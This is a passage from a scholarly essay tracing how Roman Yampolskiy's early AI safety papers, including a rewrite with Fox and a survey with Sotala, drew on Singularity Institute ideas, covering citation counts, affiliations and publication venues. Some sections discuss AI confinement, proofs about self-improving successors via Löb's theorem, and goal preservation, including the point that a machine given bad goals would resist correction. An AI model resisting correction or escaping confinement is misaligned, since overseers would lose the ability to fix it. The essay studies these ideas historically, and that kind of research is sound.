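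The disagreement with Hanson is largely about how fast self-improvement would happen and how widely it would spread, and neither side had much evidence. Even if there were many equal machines, the law might protect only them and not people. Still, "incorrect" is too strong a word for Hanson's forecast. Yampolskiy and Fox have good grounds for their weaker claim in the next sentence, that nobody can assume a superintelligence will obey the law.

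Hanson's post had critics at the Institute too. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter in the same Springer volume, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cite it as an example of the proposal to build rule-abiding machines. They object that rules conflict with one another and leave gaps, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots. This is a poor objection to Hanson, who was writing about courts and trade between parties with different values and did not propose to program the law into machines.

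### Minds, goals and values

If laws will not constrain a superintelligence, its safety depends on what it wants, and the rewrite adds three ideas about that. One is that most possible minds are nothing like ours. Human brains and goals evolved in particular environments, so a newly designed mind will resemble ours only if its designers copy it. The companion chapter gives two examples of powerful processes that work without a humanlike mind. Evolution has produced living things that no engineer could build, though it is not conscious and does not plan. Markets often allocate goods better than central planners, though nobody in the market need intend the overall result.

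Yampolskiy and Fox also cite AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI can pursue any reward that a computer could calculate, so its definition of intelligence does not require a goal that is good for people. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it, but it is enough to show that great intelligence does not logically require benevolence.

Yampolskiy and Fox write that goals favouring human welfare are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. This does not show that a real AGI will probably have alien goals, because engineers do not pick goals at random. Nearly all possible arrangements of metal parts fail to fly, but engineers can still build aircraft. The companion chapter says that the first AGIs will have goals chosen to serve people, and that goals directed at others' benefit will be the default for artificial agents. The danger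 therefore requires designers to try to give an AGI a good goal and fail.

The second idea is goal preservation, which comes from Omohundro. Suppose a machine's goal is to protect a forest, and someone offers to modify it so that it wants timber instead. The machine judges the offer by its current goal, so it refuses, because the modification would lead it to cut down trees. Yampolskiy and Fox illustrate this with an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. They count goal preservation as good news, since a machine with good goals would help to protect them through every upgrade. But a machine mistakenly given bad goals would resist correction just as firmly, so they require safe goals "from the beginning" in the rewrite.

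The third idea, from Yudkowsky, is that human values are too complex to reduce to one formula. Muehlhauser and Helm explain the problem with a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that says it will return in fifty years to enforce whatever moral principles it receives, literally and forever. Suppose people tell it to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Because people's desires are inconsistent and often conflict with other people's, the genie might satisfy more desires by rewiring everyone's brain so that they only want to lie quietly on the ground.

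Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that a goal system must take account of "the entire ensemble of human values simultaneously". The genie example supports this conclusion only for a machine that has unlimited power and maximizes its score. A machine that stopped at a modest target would have less reason to rewire anyone. If the standard really is every human value at once, they do not know how to meet it, since in the same paper they call human values a "complex and inconsistent mixture".

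### Löb's theorem

Even if designers found the right goals, they would still want proof that the machine's successors kept them. Yampolskiy and Fox report a mathematical obstacle to this, which is that a consistent and sufficiently strong system cannot prove its own soundness. They call this result Löb's theorem, but it is a consequence of the more surprising theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

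Let T be a formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any sentence in its language. If T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

One example is the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. Most mathematicians would accept that if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true, because they trust T. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove that conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

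If T could prove its own soundness, meaning that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves S, then S" for every sentence S, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

Suppose a machine runs a dam and may open a gate only after proving in T that opening it is safe. It designs a faster successor that will use T and follow the same rule. Before handing over control, it must establish that any opening the successor proves safe really is safe. For each opening, it must prove in T that "if T proves this opening safe, then this opening is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves the opening safe. The old machine therefore has no general proof that the successor's reasoning is reliable, which it needs to hand over decisions it has never examined.

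A partial workaround is to let each successor reason in a weaker system. The first machine would use T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and its successor would use T alone. For a thousand generations, the designers would start with a thousand such assumptions stacked on one another, and each generation would use one up. Enough assumptions would satisfy the wording of the grand challenge, which requires thousands of generations. But every machine would accept fewer proofs than its maker did, and the last one could not approve a successor that reasons in a system as strong as its own.

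The theorem limits what can be proved, and a successor may be safe even if its maker can't prove it. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, but they trust it because it has worked. A machine that accepted strong evidence in place of proof would avoid the theorem's limit but lose the certainty that Yampolskiy and Fox had asked for. They are rightly cautious and say only that the theorem "may" make such proofs impossible. Researchers at the Institute continued to work on the problem, and MIRI published an introduction to it by Patrick LaVictoire in 2015.

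### Co-author, format or change of mind

The rewrite's greater length and different readers could explain some of the changes, but probably not all of them. It takes up ten pages of *Topoi*, against eight in the conference volume, and appeared in a special issue on the ethics of building intelligent machines. The extra space could account for the Asilomar precedent and some of the added qualifications. Reviewers for such an issue might well have objected to a title that called their subject a wrong approach, or to the bare claim that machines can't feel pain. But the extra space doesn't explain why "elegantly put" became "incorrect", and those reviewers are unlikely to have asked for material on goal preservation and Löb's theorem, which were subjects of discussion around the Institute.

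Yampolskiy may instead have changed his mind in the months after the conference. He had already warned in the Singularity Paradox paper that machines would find loopholes in human law, which gives this explanation some support. Yampolskiy and Fox cite that paper when they argue that no set of rules can cover every situation. To this extent, the rewrite resolves a conflict between two of his own papers.

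Yampolskiy's 2013 interview with Muehlhauser is evidence against a deeper change in his views. Muehlhauser opened by quoting the line about machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", and Yampolskiy defended it without mentioning that he had since published a different version. He said that safety engineering works only for machines that are not fully autonomous, whereas the rewrite had presented it as the way to make a self-improving superintelligence safe. He also called every step toward friendly AI "simply impossible", partly because human values are inconsistent, which the rewrite had treated as a difficulty for researchers to overcome.

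The clearest conflict is over goal preservation. The companion chapter says that humans sometimes change their values on reflection, but that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would not, because a change would make its present goals harder to achieve. In the interview, Yampolskiy compared a machine that stops being friendly to a person who loses religious faith. He was reasoning from human minds to artificial ones, which the companion chapter was written to discourage. Muehlhauser admitted that even rational agents will sometimes change their ultimate goals, but he hoped that researchers could identify those cases and prevent them. Yampolskiy took the admission to mean that a friendly AI might decide to become unfriendly.

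He and Fox probably published a text on which they only partly agreed, as co-authors often do, though he could have adopted Fox's view in 2012 and dropped it by 2013. Fox certainly held these views before the collaboration. His web page *AI Risk* lists the 2010 paper with Shulman, "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence", and an October 2011 talk in Jerusalem called "Morality and Super-Optimizers". The rewrite cites the paper in the passage that rejects Hanson, and the talk where it says that machines should not behave as humans do. Fox also published a magazine article in 2011 on whether unfeeling AIs could help people fulfil their deepest values, which is the hope the rewrite ends up with. He later bet Hanson on whether AGI designed from scratch or a society of emulated human minds would take over the world.

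The timing is also consistent with Fox's influence. For Löb's theorem, Yampolskiy and Fox cite a talk that Yudkowsky gave at the Singularity Summit in New York in mid-October 2011, less than two weeks after Yampolskiy spoke in Thessaloniki. Yampolskiy could have watched the talk online without Fox's help, so the citation alone doesn't show who introduced the theorem. But the theorem, the Gandhi example and the complexity of values all came from Yudkowsky's writing, and Fox was the co-author who belonged to Yudkowsky's organisation. Fox's influence is therefore the best explanation for the central change, from constraining machines to giving them human values.

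The associate's arrival need not explain every idea in the rewrite that resembles the Institute's. The 2011 paper had already suggested experiments with "non-anthropomorphic minds", and Yampolskiy continued to work on the subject alone. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), he treated all minds as software, argued that there are infinitely many of them and proposed a new field, "intellectology", to study them. The companion chapter had based its diagram of possible minds on one by Yudkowsky. The 2014 paper began instead with the philosopher Aaron Sloman, whose "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" was published in 1984, sixteen years before the Institute existed.

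## Whom the papers cite

The 2012 rewrite differs from the 2011 engineering paper in its references as well as its argument. Yampolskiy's 2011 paper lists 49 references, one of them from the Institute. The rewrite, by Yampolskiy and Fox, lists 89, thirteen of them by people at the Institute. The Institute counts depend on how one sorts the entries.

### The groups and the counts

The table below covers every paper except the confinement paper, which drew most on computer security, so the table understates that field's influence. The figures for the 2012 rewrite come from the Institute's own edition, which differs slightly from the version in *Topoi*.

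Each entry is grouped according to the author of the cited work. Authors count under the Institute or the FHI if they had worked there or been associates by the time the citing paper came out, even if the cited work is older. Papers by Fox and Sotala therefore count under the Institute, unless Yampolskiy was a co-author. Anything Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote counts as his own work. "Other futurists and AGI researchers" are people outside the two institutes who wrote about superintelligence or tried to build AGI, such as Drexler, Hanson and Hibbard. The last group includes philosophers (such as Chalmers), novelists, journalists and scientists from other fields.

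| Group | 2011 engineering paper | Singularity Paradox paper | 2012 rewrite | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute and LessWrong | 1 (2%) | 11 (15%) | 13 (15%) | 20 (6%) |
| The Institute and the FHI jointly | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| The FHI | 1 (2%) | 3 (4%) | 3 (3%) | 18 (6%) |
| Other futurists and AGI researchers | 4 (8%) | 26 (35%) | 13 (15%) | 82 (26%) |
| Machine ethics | 21 (43%) | 3 (4%) | 23 (26%) | 46 (15%) |
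| Other computer science | 4 (8%) | 9 (12%) | 8 (9%) | 40 (13%) |
| Yampolskiy's own work | 11 (22%) | 3 (4%) | 9 (10%) | 3 (1%) |
| Doubtful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (1%) |
| Everything else | 7 (14%) | 19 (25%) | 19 (21%) | 98 (31%) |
| Total | 49 | 75 | 89 | 314 |

Three of the four doubtful entries are by Gwern Branwen, Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey, whose ties to the Institute were loose or changing. The fourth is a LessWrong post in which Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, criticised the Institute. Counting all four as the Institute's would raise its share of the survey only from 6 to 8 percent.

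Goertzel is harder to classify. He held the title of director of research at the Institute for a time, but he ran his own AGI projects and criticised the Institute's main idea. Kurzweil sat on its board for some years. Both are in the table as other futurists and AGI researchers. Counting them with the Institute would raise its share from 15 to 23 percent in the Singularity Paradox paper, from 15 to 17 percent in the 2012 rewrite and from 6 to 13 percent in the survey. Its share in the 2011 engineering paper would stay at 2 percent, because Yampolskiy cited neither of them there.

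Two people sorting the survey's 314 entries would also disagree about a few that fall between machine ethics, computer science and philosophy. The rows for the Institute and the FHI are more reliable because they depend mostly on who worked where.

### Two lists by one author

Yampolskiy was the sole author of both the 2011 engineering paper and the Singularity Paradox paper, which come from the same conference. The Institute has one entry in the engineering paper's reference list and eleven in the other, so the low number cannot mean that he did not know the Institute's work.

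Much of the engineering paper's reference list comes from two passages. Machine ethics is the largest group in the list, and 20 of its 21 entries appear in the opening paragraph, where Yampolskiy lists the branches of the field that he criticises. Ten more entries come from a single sentence recommending artimetrics as training for the experts who would review questions to a confined AI. All ten are his own papers, six on recognising avatar faces and four on identifying bots and other programs. They show his expertise in telling artificial agents apart, but none is about controlling a superintelligence.

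The only Institute publication in Yampolskiy's reference list is *Reducing Long-term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to AI risk on the Institute's website. He cites it only in his conclusion, next to his remark about the Institute's advocacy. The citation is evidence that the Institute existed and campaigned, and no argument in the paper depends on it.

In the engineering paper, Yampolskiy cites no source for the arguments that most resemble the Institute's: that AGIs will be capable of recursive self-improvement and that they could make humankind extinct. In the Singularity Paradox paper, he makes the same two claims and cites Good for the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom for extinction.

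### Bostrom's idea at Yudkowsky's address

For the Oracle AI, both conference papers cite "Bostrom, N.: Oracle AI (2008)", followed by a LessWrong address. The address leads to "The Rhythm of Disagreement", a post Yudkowsky published in June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Hanson. The post moved to LessWrong when that site opened the following year.

The post is about how to disagree with people whose judgment one respects, and the Oracle AI is one of its examples. Yudkowsky recalls that Bostrom once asked him whether it would make sense to build an AI that only answered questions and then ask it about Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that this would be no easier in theory than building a Friendly AI. The oracle would still need goals to decide how to use its computing power, and because answering a question changes the asker's mind, it would also have to know which side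 effects to avoid. Bostrom was not fully convinced, and Yudkowsky kept returning to the idea because he took Bostrom's doubt seriously.

Yampolskiy credits the right person but leaves out Yudkowsky's objection to the idea. In the Singularity Paradox paper, he mentions a claim that an oracle could help people build a superintelligence that would be safe without restrictions. Bostrom suggested this use in Yudkowsky's story, though Yampolskiy does not say who made the claim. The table counts the entry for the FHI because Bostrom had the idea. It would count for the Institute if the table recorded where Yampolskiy read it.

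Yampolskiy and Fox replaced this entry with a forthcoming journal paper on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. This was better scholarship because readers could now consult a full analysis by the idea's originator, but it removed the only sign that the idea had reached Yampolskiy through the Institute's founder. In the same post, Yudkowsky says that Bostrom had seen the problem of Friendly AI at least two years before he did, which makes it harder to give a simple account of who influenced whom.

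### Thirteen new entries in the rewrite

Yampolskiy and Fox dropped the Institute's introduction to AI risk, so all thirteen Institute entries in their list are new. Yampolskiy had already cited three of them in the Singularity Paradox paper: Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box games, his 2008 chapter on AI risk, and the paper by Fox and Shulman. The other ten appear in neither of his conference papers. He could hardly have cited all of them earlier, since they include chapters still awaiting publication and talks that Yudkowsky and Fox gave in October 2011, after the Thessaloniki conference. Still, Fox was an Institute associate, and the citations of his colleagues' unpublished work are what one would expect if he supplied many of the additions.

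One of the ten is a message that Michael Vassar, later the Institute's president, sent in 2005 to SL4, a futurist mailing list that Yudkowsky had started. Yampolskiy and Fox cite it and the confinement paper to support the claim that complete physical isolation is impossible. Few academic authors would have known of the message.

The rewrite cites 23 works on machine ethics, up from 21. It cites only three of Yampolskiy's papers on recognising avatars and bots, down from ten, which made room for work closer to the subject. Yampolskiy and Fox also added missing sources. In 2011 Yampolskiy wrote that "some have argued" that the grand challenge cannot be solved, without naming anyone, and the rewrite cites de Garis, Legg and Goertzel for this claim.

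### Citing the Institute's critics

Yampolskiy also cites Legg and Goertzel in the Singularity Paradox paper, among six works against Friendly AI. Three are by Goertzel, two are by Hibbard, and one is Legg's "Friendly AI is Bunk". The table counts all six as work by other futurists and AGI researchers, but they are about the Institute's proposal. Hibbard's two, "Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" and "Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory", name the Institute by its initials. Adding the six critical works to the Institute's own eleven gives seventeen entries out of 75 that present or attack its ideas.

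Yampolskiy reports very little of what the critics said. He writes that some people think a friendly self-improving machine is impossible and that the approach has received "a significant dose of criticisms", but he still recommends it to mainstream researchers. In his 2003 critique, Hibbard objected that the Institute neglected politics. He argued that powerful organisations would build AI to serve their own interests unless the public made governments regulate it. That objection is directly relevant to the paper's category of preventing development, but Yampolskiy does not mention it there.

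Yampolskiy cites a copy of Legg's essay on Common Sense Atheism, the blog of Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the Institute in late 2011. Yampolskiy therefore found even this attack on Friendly AI on the website of someone who was about to lead its main supporters. People at the Institute were collecting and circulating arguments against their own position, so citing a critic is weak evidence that an author was reading outside their circle.

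Yampolskiy also cites someone he disagrees with. One of the Institute's eleven entries is Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box games, and Yampolskiy, who favoured confining AI, introduces Yudkowsky as the researcher who "did the most to discredit" the approach.

### How often an entry appears

A reference list counts each work once, no matter how often a paper cites it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter ten times in the first six pages of the survey, for the claim that AGI could threaten human existence, the complexity of human values, a definition of intelligence and the likelihood of a hard takeoff. Many of the listed works on psychology and philosophy may support only one sentence each. The Institute therefore influenced the survey's framing of the danger more than its 6 percent share suggests.

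The Institute's influence on the range of proposals was smaller. Goertzel wrote, co-wrote or edited 17 of the 314 works, compared with nine for Yudkowsky, eight for Hibbard and six for Hanson. An Institute researcher who only wanted to promote his employer's views would not have needed to cite so much of Goertzel's and Hibbard's work.

There are also fewer machine ethics entries than there might have been, because Sotala and Yampolskiy left out most work on narrow AI. In a footnote explaining this, they treat researchers on the ethics of AGI as a separate community and suggest "AI safety engineering" as a possible name for its subject. Yampolskiy had presented AI safety engineering as a new discipline in 2011.

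Readers tracing particular claims in the survey need the later correction, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Corrigendum* (2015). It reorders the works of Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard and Yudkowsky in the reference list because the numbers in the text had pointed to the wrong ones. In the original list, for example, the number attached to Yudkowsky's remark that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you" led to a LessWrong post called "Value is fragile" instead of the 2008 chapter. The correction does not affect the totals.

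### Diana Gordon and agents that learn

In the 2011 engineering paper, Yampolskiy cites one line of technical work that was independent of the Institute. "Some concrete work in this important area has already begun", he writes, citing three works by Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory who also published as Gordon-Spears and Spears. She presented the first, "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers", at a leading machine learning conference in 1998, two years before the Institute was founded. The paper is about checking software, and its title refers to dangerous machines in science fiction.

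Gordon worked on agents whose plans consist of a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Before using such a plan, engineers can run a program that explores every state the agent can reach and checks whether a required property holds, for instance that the agent never enters a forbidden state. If the agent then learns and changes its plan, the earlier check no longer applies.

Repeating the full check after every change can take too long, especially when several agents work together. Five agents with ten states each have up to 100,000 combined states, and ten such agents have up to ten billion. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain kinds of property, so the agent can make them without a new check. For other changes, she designed faster methods that reuse the earlier check's results and concentrate on what the change could have affected.

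Suppose a delivery robot must never drive with its door open. Its plan has rules for opening the door, closing it and setting off, and no sequence of them leads to driving with the door open. If the robot learns to drop one of these rules, it is still safe and needs no new check, because removing a step cannot create a new route to the forbidden state. But learning to set off right after unloading, without closing the door, changes where a step leads. The new plan breaks the requirement, and only a fresh check would catch the problem.

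Gordon's first result solves a small version of Yampolskiy's grand challenge. If the original plan is safe and the agent may make only changes that preserve safety, then the plan stays safe after any number of changes. A single proof covers them all, so the risk of a mistaken proof does not grow with each generation. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because people prove the result from outside and the agent never has to show that its own reasoning is sound.

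The method works because the agent can alter its plan but not the list of permitted changes. It also requires the designers to state the forbidden outcomes precisely. An AGI that designed its own successors would be changing far more than a plan with a few dozen states. Limiting it to changes that people had already proved safe might prevent most of the improvements that would make it useful, and nobody had a formal definition of "safe" for it to preserve.

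Yampolskiy does not use any of this or mention what Gordon proved. When he sets out the grand challenge on the next page, he instead cites J. Storrs Hall's article on self-improving AI. In the Singularity Paradox paper he cites Gordon twice, for work on "assuring the behavior of intelligent agents" and in a list of responses to Asimov's laws of robotics. Of the four papers, only the survey describes her search for safe ways of learning, and only briefly, in its discussion of formal verification. Computer scientists such as Gordon had studied a related problem before the Institute did, but her work was not the source of Yampolskiy's proposals.

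The same is true of an older paper that Yampolskiy also lists among the responses to Asimov. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, at the University of Washington, asked how a software agent could carry out orders without doing damage. They let users specify conditions the agent must not disturb and others it must restore when it has finished. A program told to free up disk space, for example, should not delete files its owner needs. The problem resembles Yampolskiy's worry about a machine that makes everyone happy by drugging them, but he does not connect the two.

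### From a citation to the origin of an idea

The reference lists show that Yampolskiy knew of Yudkowsky's main writings on Friendly AI and the AI-box games when he published his first papers on AI safety, but not how closely he had read them. The 2011 list gives Margaret Anne Pierce and John Henry as "Margaret, A., Henry, J.", and the journalist Daniel Roth as "Roh", which suggests that Yampolskiy compiled some entries in a hurry.

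A missing citation is much weaker evidence, because authors leave out what they consider common knowledge and what they have already cited elsewhere. Yampolskiy takes the distinction between legitimate and covert channels from Lampson, but neither conference paper lists Lampson in its references. A citation of Yampolskiy's own confinement paper takes the place of one to Lampson. It could also take the place of citations for any debts to the Institute that he acknowledged in that paper, and a count would include both as citations of his own work.

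The papers also borrow some ideas without citing a source. Yampolskiy illustrates the Singularity Paradox with what he calls "commonly cited examples", none of them sourced. One is a machine that surgically fixes smiles on all human faces. Yudkowsky had used a similar example in his 2008 chapter, where he argued against Hibbard's proposal to train machines on human expressions of happiness. He imagined a machine that learned to value smiling faces and covered the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. Yampolskiy cites both the chapter and Hibbard in the same paper, but for other points.

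His clearest acknowledgment of the forums is in the Singularity Paradox paper, where he introduces confinement as "a common theme in singularity discussion forums". The engineering paper has almost the same sentence but calls confinement "a common theme in AI safety research". Neither paper cites a forum discussion for the sentence.

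## Posts, funding and places of publication

Yampolskiy, Fox and Sotala all held posts of some kind at the Institute, though the dates and funding are only partly on record. But all five papers appeared in venues that the Institute did not run.

### The authors' posts

Yampolskiy worked for the University of Louisville throughout and gave only its address on the first page of the Singularity Paradox paper. His university web page also lists him, without a date, as a "Visiting Fellow of the Singularity Institute". Muehlhauser introduced him in the 2013 interview as a "past visiting fellow of MIRI". His profile at an academic repository, *Roman Yampolskiy*, lists a 2015 visiting fellowship held jointly at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that teaches reasoning skills. He seems to have held two fellowships, since one had already ended by 2013.

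The 2015 fellowship came too late to influence any of the five papers. The date of the earlier fellowship is uncertain. The Institute had a visiting fellows programme, and its director wrote in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that the man who ran it, Jasen Murray, resigned at the end of summer 2011. If Yampolskiy visited while Murray was in charge, he had spent time with the Institute's researchers before he spoke in Thessaloniki in October 2011. If he came in 2012 or 2013, the visit cannot have influenced the two conference papers as he first presented them, and it probably did not influence the confinement paper, which was in print by January 2012. It could have influenced the 2012 rewrite or the survey.

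His biographies don't mention a stipend either, so it is unclear whether the Institute ever paid him. Some later biographies also describe him as a former research adviser to MIRI, again without dates. He also attended the 2012 summer programme of Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and which was separate from the Institute despite the similar name.

More is known about Fox's post. In the discussion under a LessWrong announcement, *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, a reader asked whether research associates received enough support to work full time on their research. The answer was no, because the Institute would have needed more money for that. The programme let it support extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels". So the post gave Fox a title and colleagues but presumably not enough money to live on. He held it by August 2012,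 when the rewrite came out. It is unclear when he started, but he had already written his paper with Shulman in 2010.

Sotala had the strongest tie to MIRI of the three. When the survey came out as a technical report in July 2013, MIRI called him a "past MIRI researcher". Yet he gave MIRI as his affiliation in the journal version of December 2014 and in his and Yampolskiy's correction of May 2015, where Yampolskiy gave Louisville. Authors often list the institution where they did the work, so Sotala could have left MIRI by then. His affiliation also suggests that MIRI probably paid for some of the writing, although the two authors thank no funder in the journal.

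In its plan for 2011, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, proposed to recruit more research associates and build relationships with university professors. Yampolskiy and Fox fit those descriptions well. But the Institute wanted these relationships mainly to reach the professors' students, some of whom might become researchers, so the plan does not show that it wanted professors to write papers on its behalf.

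The Institute did help Yampolskiy in inexpensive ways, such as giving him publicity. Muehlhauser ended the 2013 interview by asking about *Artificial Superintelligence*, the book Yampolskiy was then writing and crowdfunding. Anyone who paid $64 could become an editor and receive an early draft to proofread, an acknowledgment and a signed copy. Yampolskiy said that advance orders would lower the cost of printing. The campaign is weak evidence that he had no generous backing from the Institute in 2013, since such backing would have reduced his need to raise money.

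### The survey before it reached a journal

The survey has two origins. Sotala and Yampolskiy write in a footnote to the journal version that it expands on discussion in an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, evidently the Singularity Paradox paper. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, was also working on "a survey of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI", according to *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short Computer History Museum biography from his time in charge.

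*[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, was the first public version of the paper. LessWrong readers had a week to comment, until 23 November 2012. The three planned to make final edits and send the paper off for review, hoping for a place in the sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, the Springer volume that contains the chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm. Sotala then took the draft down while he worked through the comments, because he feared that publishers might not like early versions in circulation.

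MIRI published the next version in July 2013 as its Technical Report 2013-2, explaining that at 60 pages it was too long for a journal. Sotala gave the length as 82 pages, and a reference list of about 19 pages may partly explain the difference. The sequel volume had not appeared, but in 2017 Springer published a related collection, co-edited by Yampolskiy, that included a version of the survey.

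By July 2013 Muehlhauser was no longer listed as an author. Sotala, who had done most of the work, did not give the reason in his announcement. In the journal, he and Yampolskiy give "special thanks" to Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process".

| | Draft | Technical report | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2012 | July 2013 | Online 19 December 2014 |
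| Authors | Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Sotala and Yampolskiy |
| Where | Announced on LessWrong | The Institute | *Physica Scripta* |
| Known readers before release | The authors' contacts | LessWrong users and others | Also two anonymous reviewers |
| The danger, in the abstract | "major damage on a global scale" | "a catastrophic risk to humanity" | "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" |
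| The proposals, in the abstract | "various proposed responses" | "the field's proposed responses" | "the field's proposed responses" |
| Safe AGIs, in the abstract | "inherently safe" | "safe due to their internal design" | "safe due to their internal design" |

The three abstracts are nearly the same. Each begins with the expectation that people will build AGI within 20 to 100 years and divides the responses into the same three categories. The journal version describes the danger a little less dramatically than the technical report. It refers to damage to human well-being, as the survey's definition of a catastrophe does, instead of a risk to humanity.

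The authors made two smaller wording changes before any journal was involved. They replaced "inherently safe", a phrase from the 2011 engineering paper, with "safe due to their internal design". The 2012 draft also described "various proposed responses", which eight months later became the responses of a "field". The draft may simply have been loosely worded, but the new phrase would also have made the subject look more established to an academic editor.

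### How a physics journal came to publish it

The authors explain this in their acknowledgments, where they thank Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, Sweden, for "organizing the event that led to this paper being formally published". The event was a meeting on emerging technologies and the future of humanity, held on 17 March 2014 by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which owns *Physica Scripta*.

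Häggström knew the survey before he invited one of its authors. On 29 July 2013, he recommended the technical report to the Swedish readers of his blog and suggested that it should be compulsory reading for AI researchers who carried on without thinking about the consequences of a breakthrough. In *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018), he admits to a "vested interest" in a book edited by Yampolskiy, because he had written one of its chapters. No such interest is on record for 2013, but he had already read some of the Institute's literature. His post that year took its picture of what might go wrong from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in which an indifferent AI uses the atoms in our bodies for something else.

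According to Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), the speakers he brought together included Sandberg from the FHI and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group that made Yampolskiy a research associate in 2015. The other four came from Swedish universities, and nobody from the Institute spoke. Karim Jebari, of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued that engineers' ways of managing risk could help reduce global catastrophic risks. Yampolskiy had been making a similar argument since 2011.

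Häggström (2014) published the abstract of Yampolskiy's own talk with the programme. It resembles the survey's abstract but differs in two ways. Yampolskiy promised a "particular focus on solutions advocated in my own work", whereas the survey covers everybody's. He also wrote that AGI might be "a positive or negative factor in the global catastrophic risk", which is almost the title of Yudkowsky's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yampolskiy had no co-author from the Institute on this talk who could have supplied the phrase.

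The Academy paid for all or part of his journey, which was the last stage in getting the survey published. The list of honours in *Roman Yampolskiy* includes a $2,500 travel grant in 2014, which came from the Academy rather than the Institute.

*Physica Scripta* received the manuscript on 15 April 2014, four weeks after the meeting. The authors could submit it so quickly because the text had existed for at least nine months. The journal accepted it on 13 November and published it online on 19 December. Häggström's editorial, *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), introduced the special issue that grew out of the meeting. In January 2015 the issue held three papers besides the editorial. Another was by Baum, on technologies that could solve great problems but might also cause a catastrophe.

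The printed version of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is labelled "Invited Comment", although the journal's website listed it as a review article. It is not clear whether Häggström or the journal's staff sent the invitation, but it resulted from the meeting. An invitation makes rejection less likely, but the paper was still reviewed. Sotala and Yampolskiy thank two anonymous reviewers, and the journal took seven months to accept it.

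The reviewers' requests are unknown, and the abstract changed only slightly. If the two reviewers were physicists, they might have checked the clarity of the argument but been unable to judge the literature. If they were specialists in AGI risk, they probably came from the small group of people the survey discusses, many of whom had already commented.

The acknowledgements give some idea of how small that group was. Besides Muehlhauser and Häggström, the authors thank 47 people by name, as well as the two reviewers and several LessWrong users. At least five of the 47 had worked for the Institute or been its associates, among them Fox, Shulman and Vassar. The list also includes critics of the Institute, as well as the logician Dana Scott and Vincent Müller, who had edited Yampolskiy's two conference papers. Their comments were a real test of the survey, in some ways a better one than two anonymous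 reports, but the authors chose many of the readers themselves.

LessWrong readers had been the first to see this material, and Yampolskiy later presented it at a LessWrong meet-up at Google's offices in Tel Aviv, apparently by June 2014. His University of Louisville list of invited talks gives the title as "Artificial General Intelligence: a Survey of Safety Proposals".

### The other editors

At the end of the 2011 engineering paper, Yampolskiy called on contributors to the conference volume and its readers to found peer-reviewed journals and conferences for AI safety research. Until then, people had argued about superintelligence mostly on forums and blogs. He expected more scientists to work on the subject and begin running experiments once they had somewhere respectable to publish. For his own papers, he relied on editors in philosophy and related fields who were already interested in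 the subject.

Müller organised the Thessaloniki conference and edited its proceedings. He accepted both of Yampolskiy's conference papers, including one whose title attacked machine ethics. It is unclear how closely anyone reviewed the written versions. Conference volumes are usually easier to get into than journals, but Müller also edited the special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* that published Bostrom's paper on the goals of superintelligent machines. Müller had no post at the Institute, but he later held a fellowship at the FHI, which was close to it. There he and Bostrom surveyed experts on when AI would reach the human level. His choice of papers was therefore independent of the Institute's management but not of the wider circle around it.

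Marcello Guarini, a Canadian philosopher who had published on machine ethics and was on the other side of the debate, edited the special issue of *Topoi* in which the 2012 rewrite appeared. *Topoi* is a peer-reviewed philosophy journal, but the reviewers' reports on this paper are not public. In the same issue, Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord published an article on how to build a moral machine, a project Yampolskiy had called a wrong approach a year earlier. Bringsjord also had no sympathy for the Institute's main idea, and co-wrote a chapter called "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith instead of evidence.

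Publication in *Topoi* is the best evidence that outsiders took the argument seriously. It is less convincing as evidence of Yampolskiy's independence, because the rewritten paper replaced several of his ideas with the Institute's. Guarini gave a machine ethics audience the version that Fox had helped to write. The Institute then issued its own edition of that version, as it did with much of its associates' work.

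### Chalmers and the Singularity Summit

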